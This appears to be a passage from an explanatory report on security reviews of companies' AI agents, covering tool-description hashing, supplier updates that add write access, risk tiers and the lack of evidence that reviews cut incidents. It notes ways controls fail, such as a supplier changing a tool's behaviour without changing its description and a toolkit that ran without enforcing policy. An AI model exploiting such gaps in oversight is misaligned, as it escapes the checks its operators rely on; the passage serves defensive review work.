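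Suppliers' updates are easy to miss because they require no action from the company. For example, OpenAI describes a connection that can only read data until an update lets it write as well. It advises companies to block the new function until its owner has reviewed it. Software can detect some of these changes. Schneider recommends storing a hash of each tool's description when the company approves it, then comparing the hash each time the agent uses the tool. A changed description would require a new approval. But the hash would still match if a supplier changed what the tool does without changing its description, so the company also needs to limit what the tool can reach.

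AIVSS proposes that a committee rate each agent as high, moderate or low risk and review riskier agents in more depth. The government agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Dana's assistant reads confidential customer records, so a company that followed this advice strictly would probably reject it at the first drawing in the review.

### Do these reviews reduce incidents?

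None of these guides reports a study comparing incidents at companies that review their agents with those at companies that don't. Their recommendations are based mainly on expert judgement, experience with older software and examples of attacks.

Some evidence suggests that reviews find faults. Microsoft credits an outside security team with identifying several ways its toolkit could run without enforcing anything, including the missing-policy problem. Schneider reports repeatedly finding gaps in clients' earlier threat models but gives no figures. Schneider also cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which people found attack trees, diagrams of the steps in an attack, easy to understand and useful. This supports using the diagrams, but the study didn't measure whether they prevented attacks.

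The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that test results can change with small differences in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these problems make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This applies most strongly to tests of how a model behaves. Testing whether a service accepts a revoked token is much easier, and the result doesn't depend on a prompt's wording.

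A useful study would need to follow similar agents with and without reviews and count incidents the same way for both. Simply comparing companies could mislead, because those that carry out reviews may already be more careful. They may also report more incidents after improving their logs, because they can detect emails like Friday's that they would previously have attributed to an employee. Companies could begin by publishing their drill results, including the share of actions they traced to a principal and the time from revocation to the last action. These figures would show whether the controls improve from one review to the next, but not whether reviews prevent incidents.
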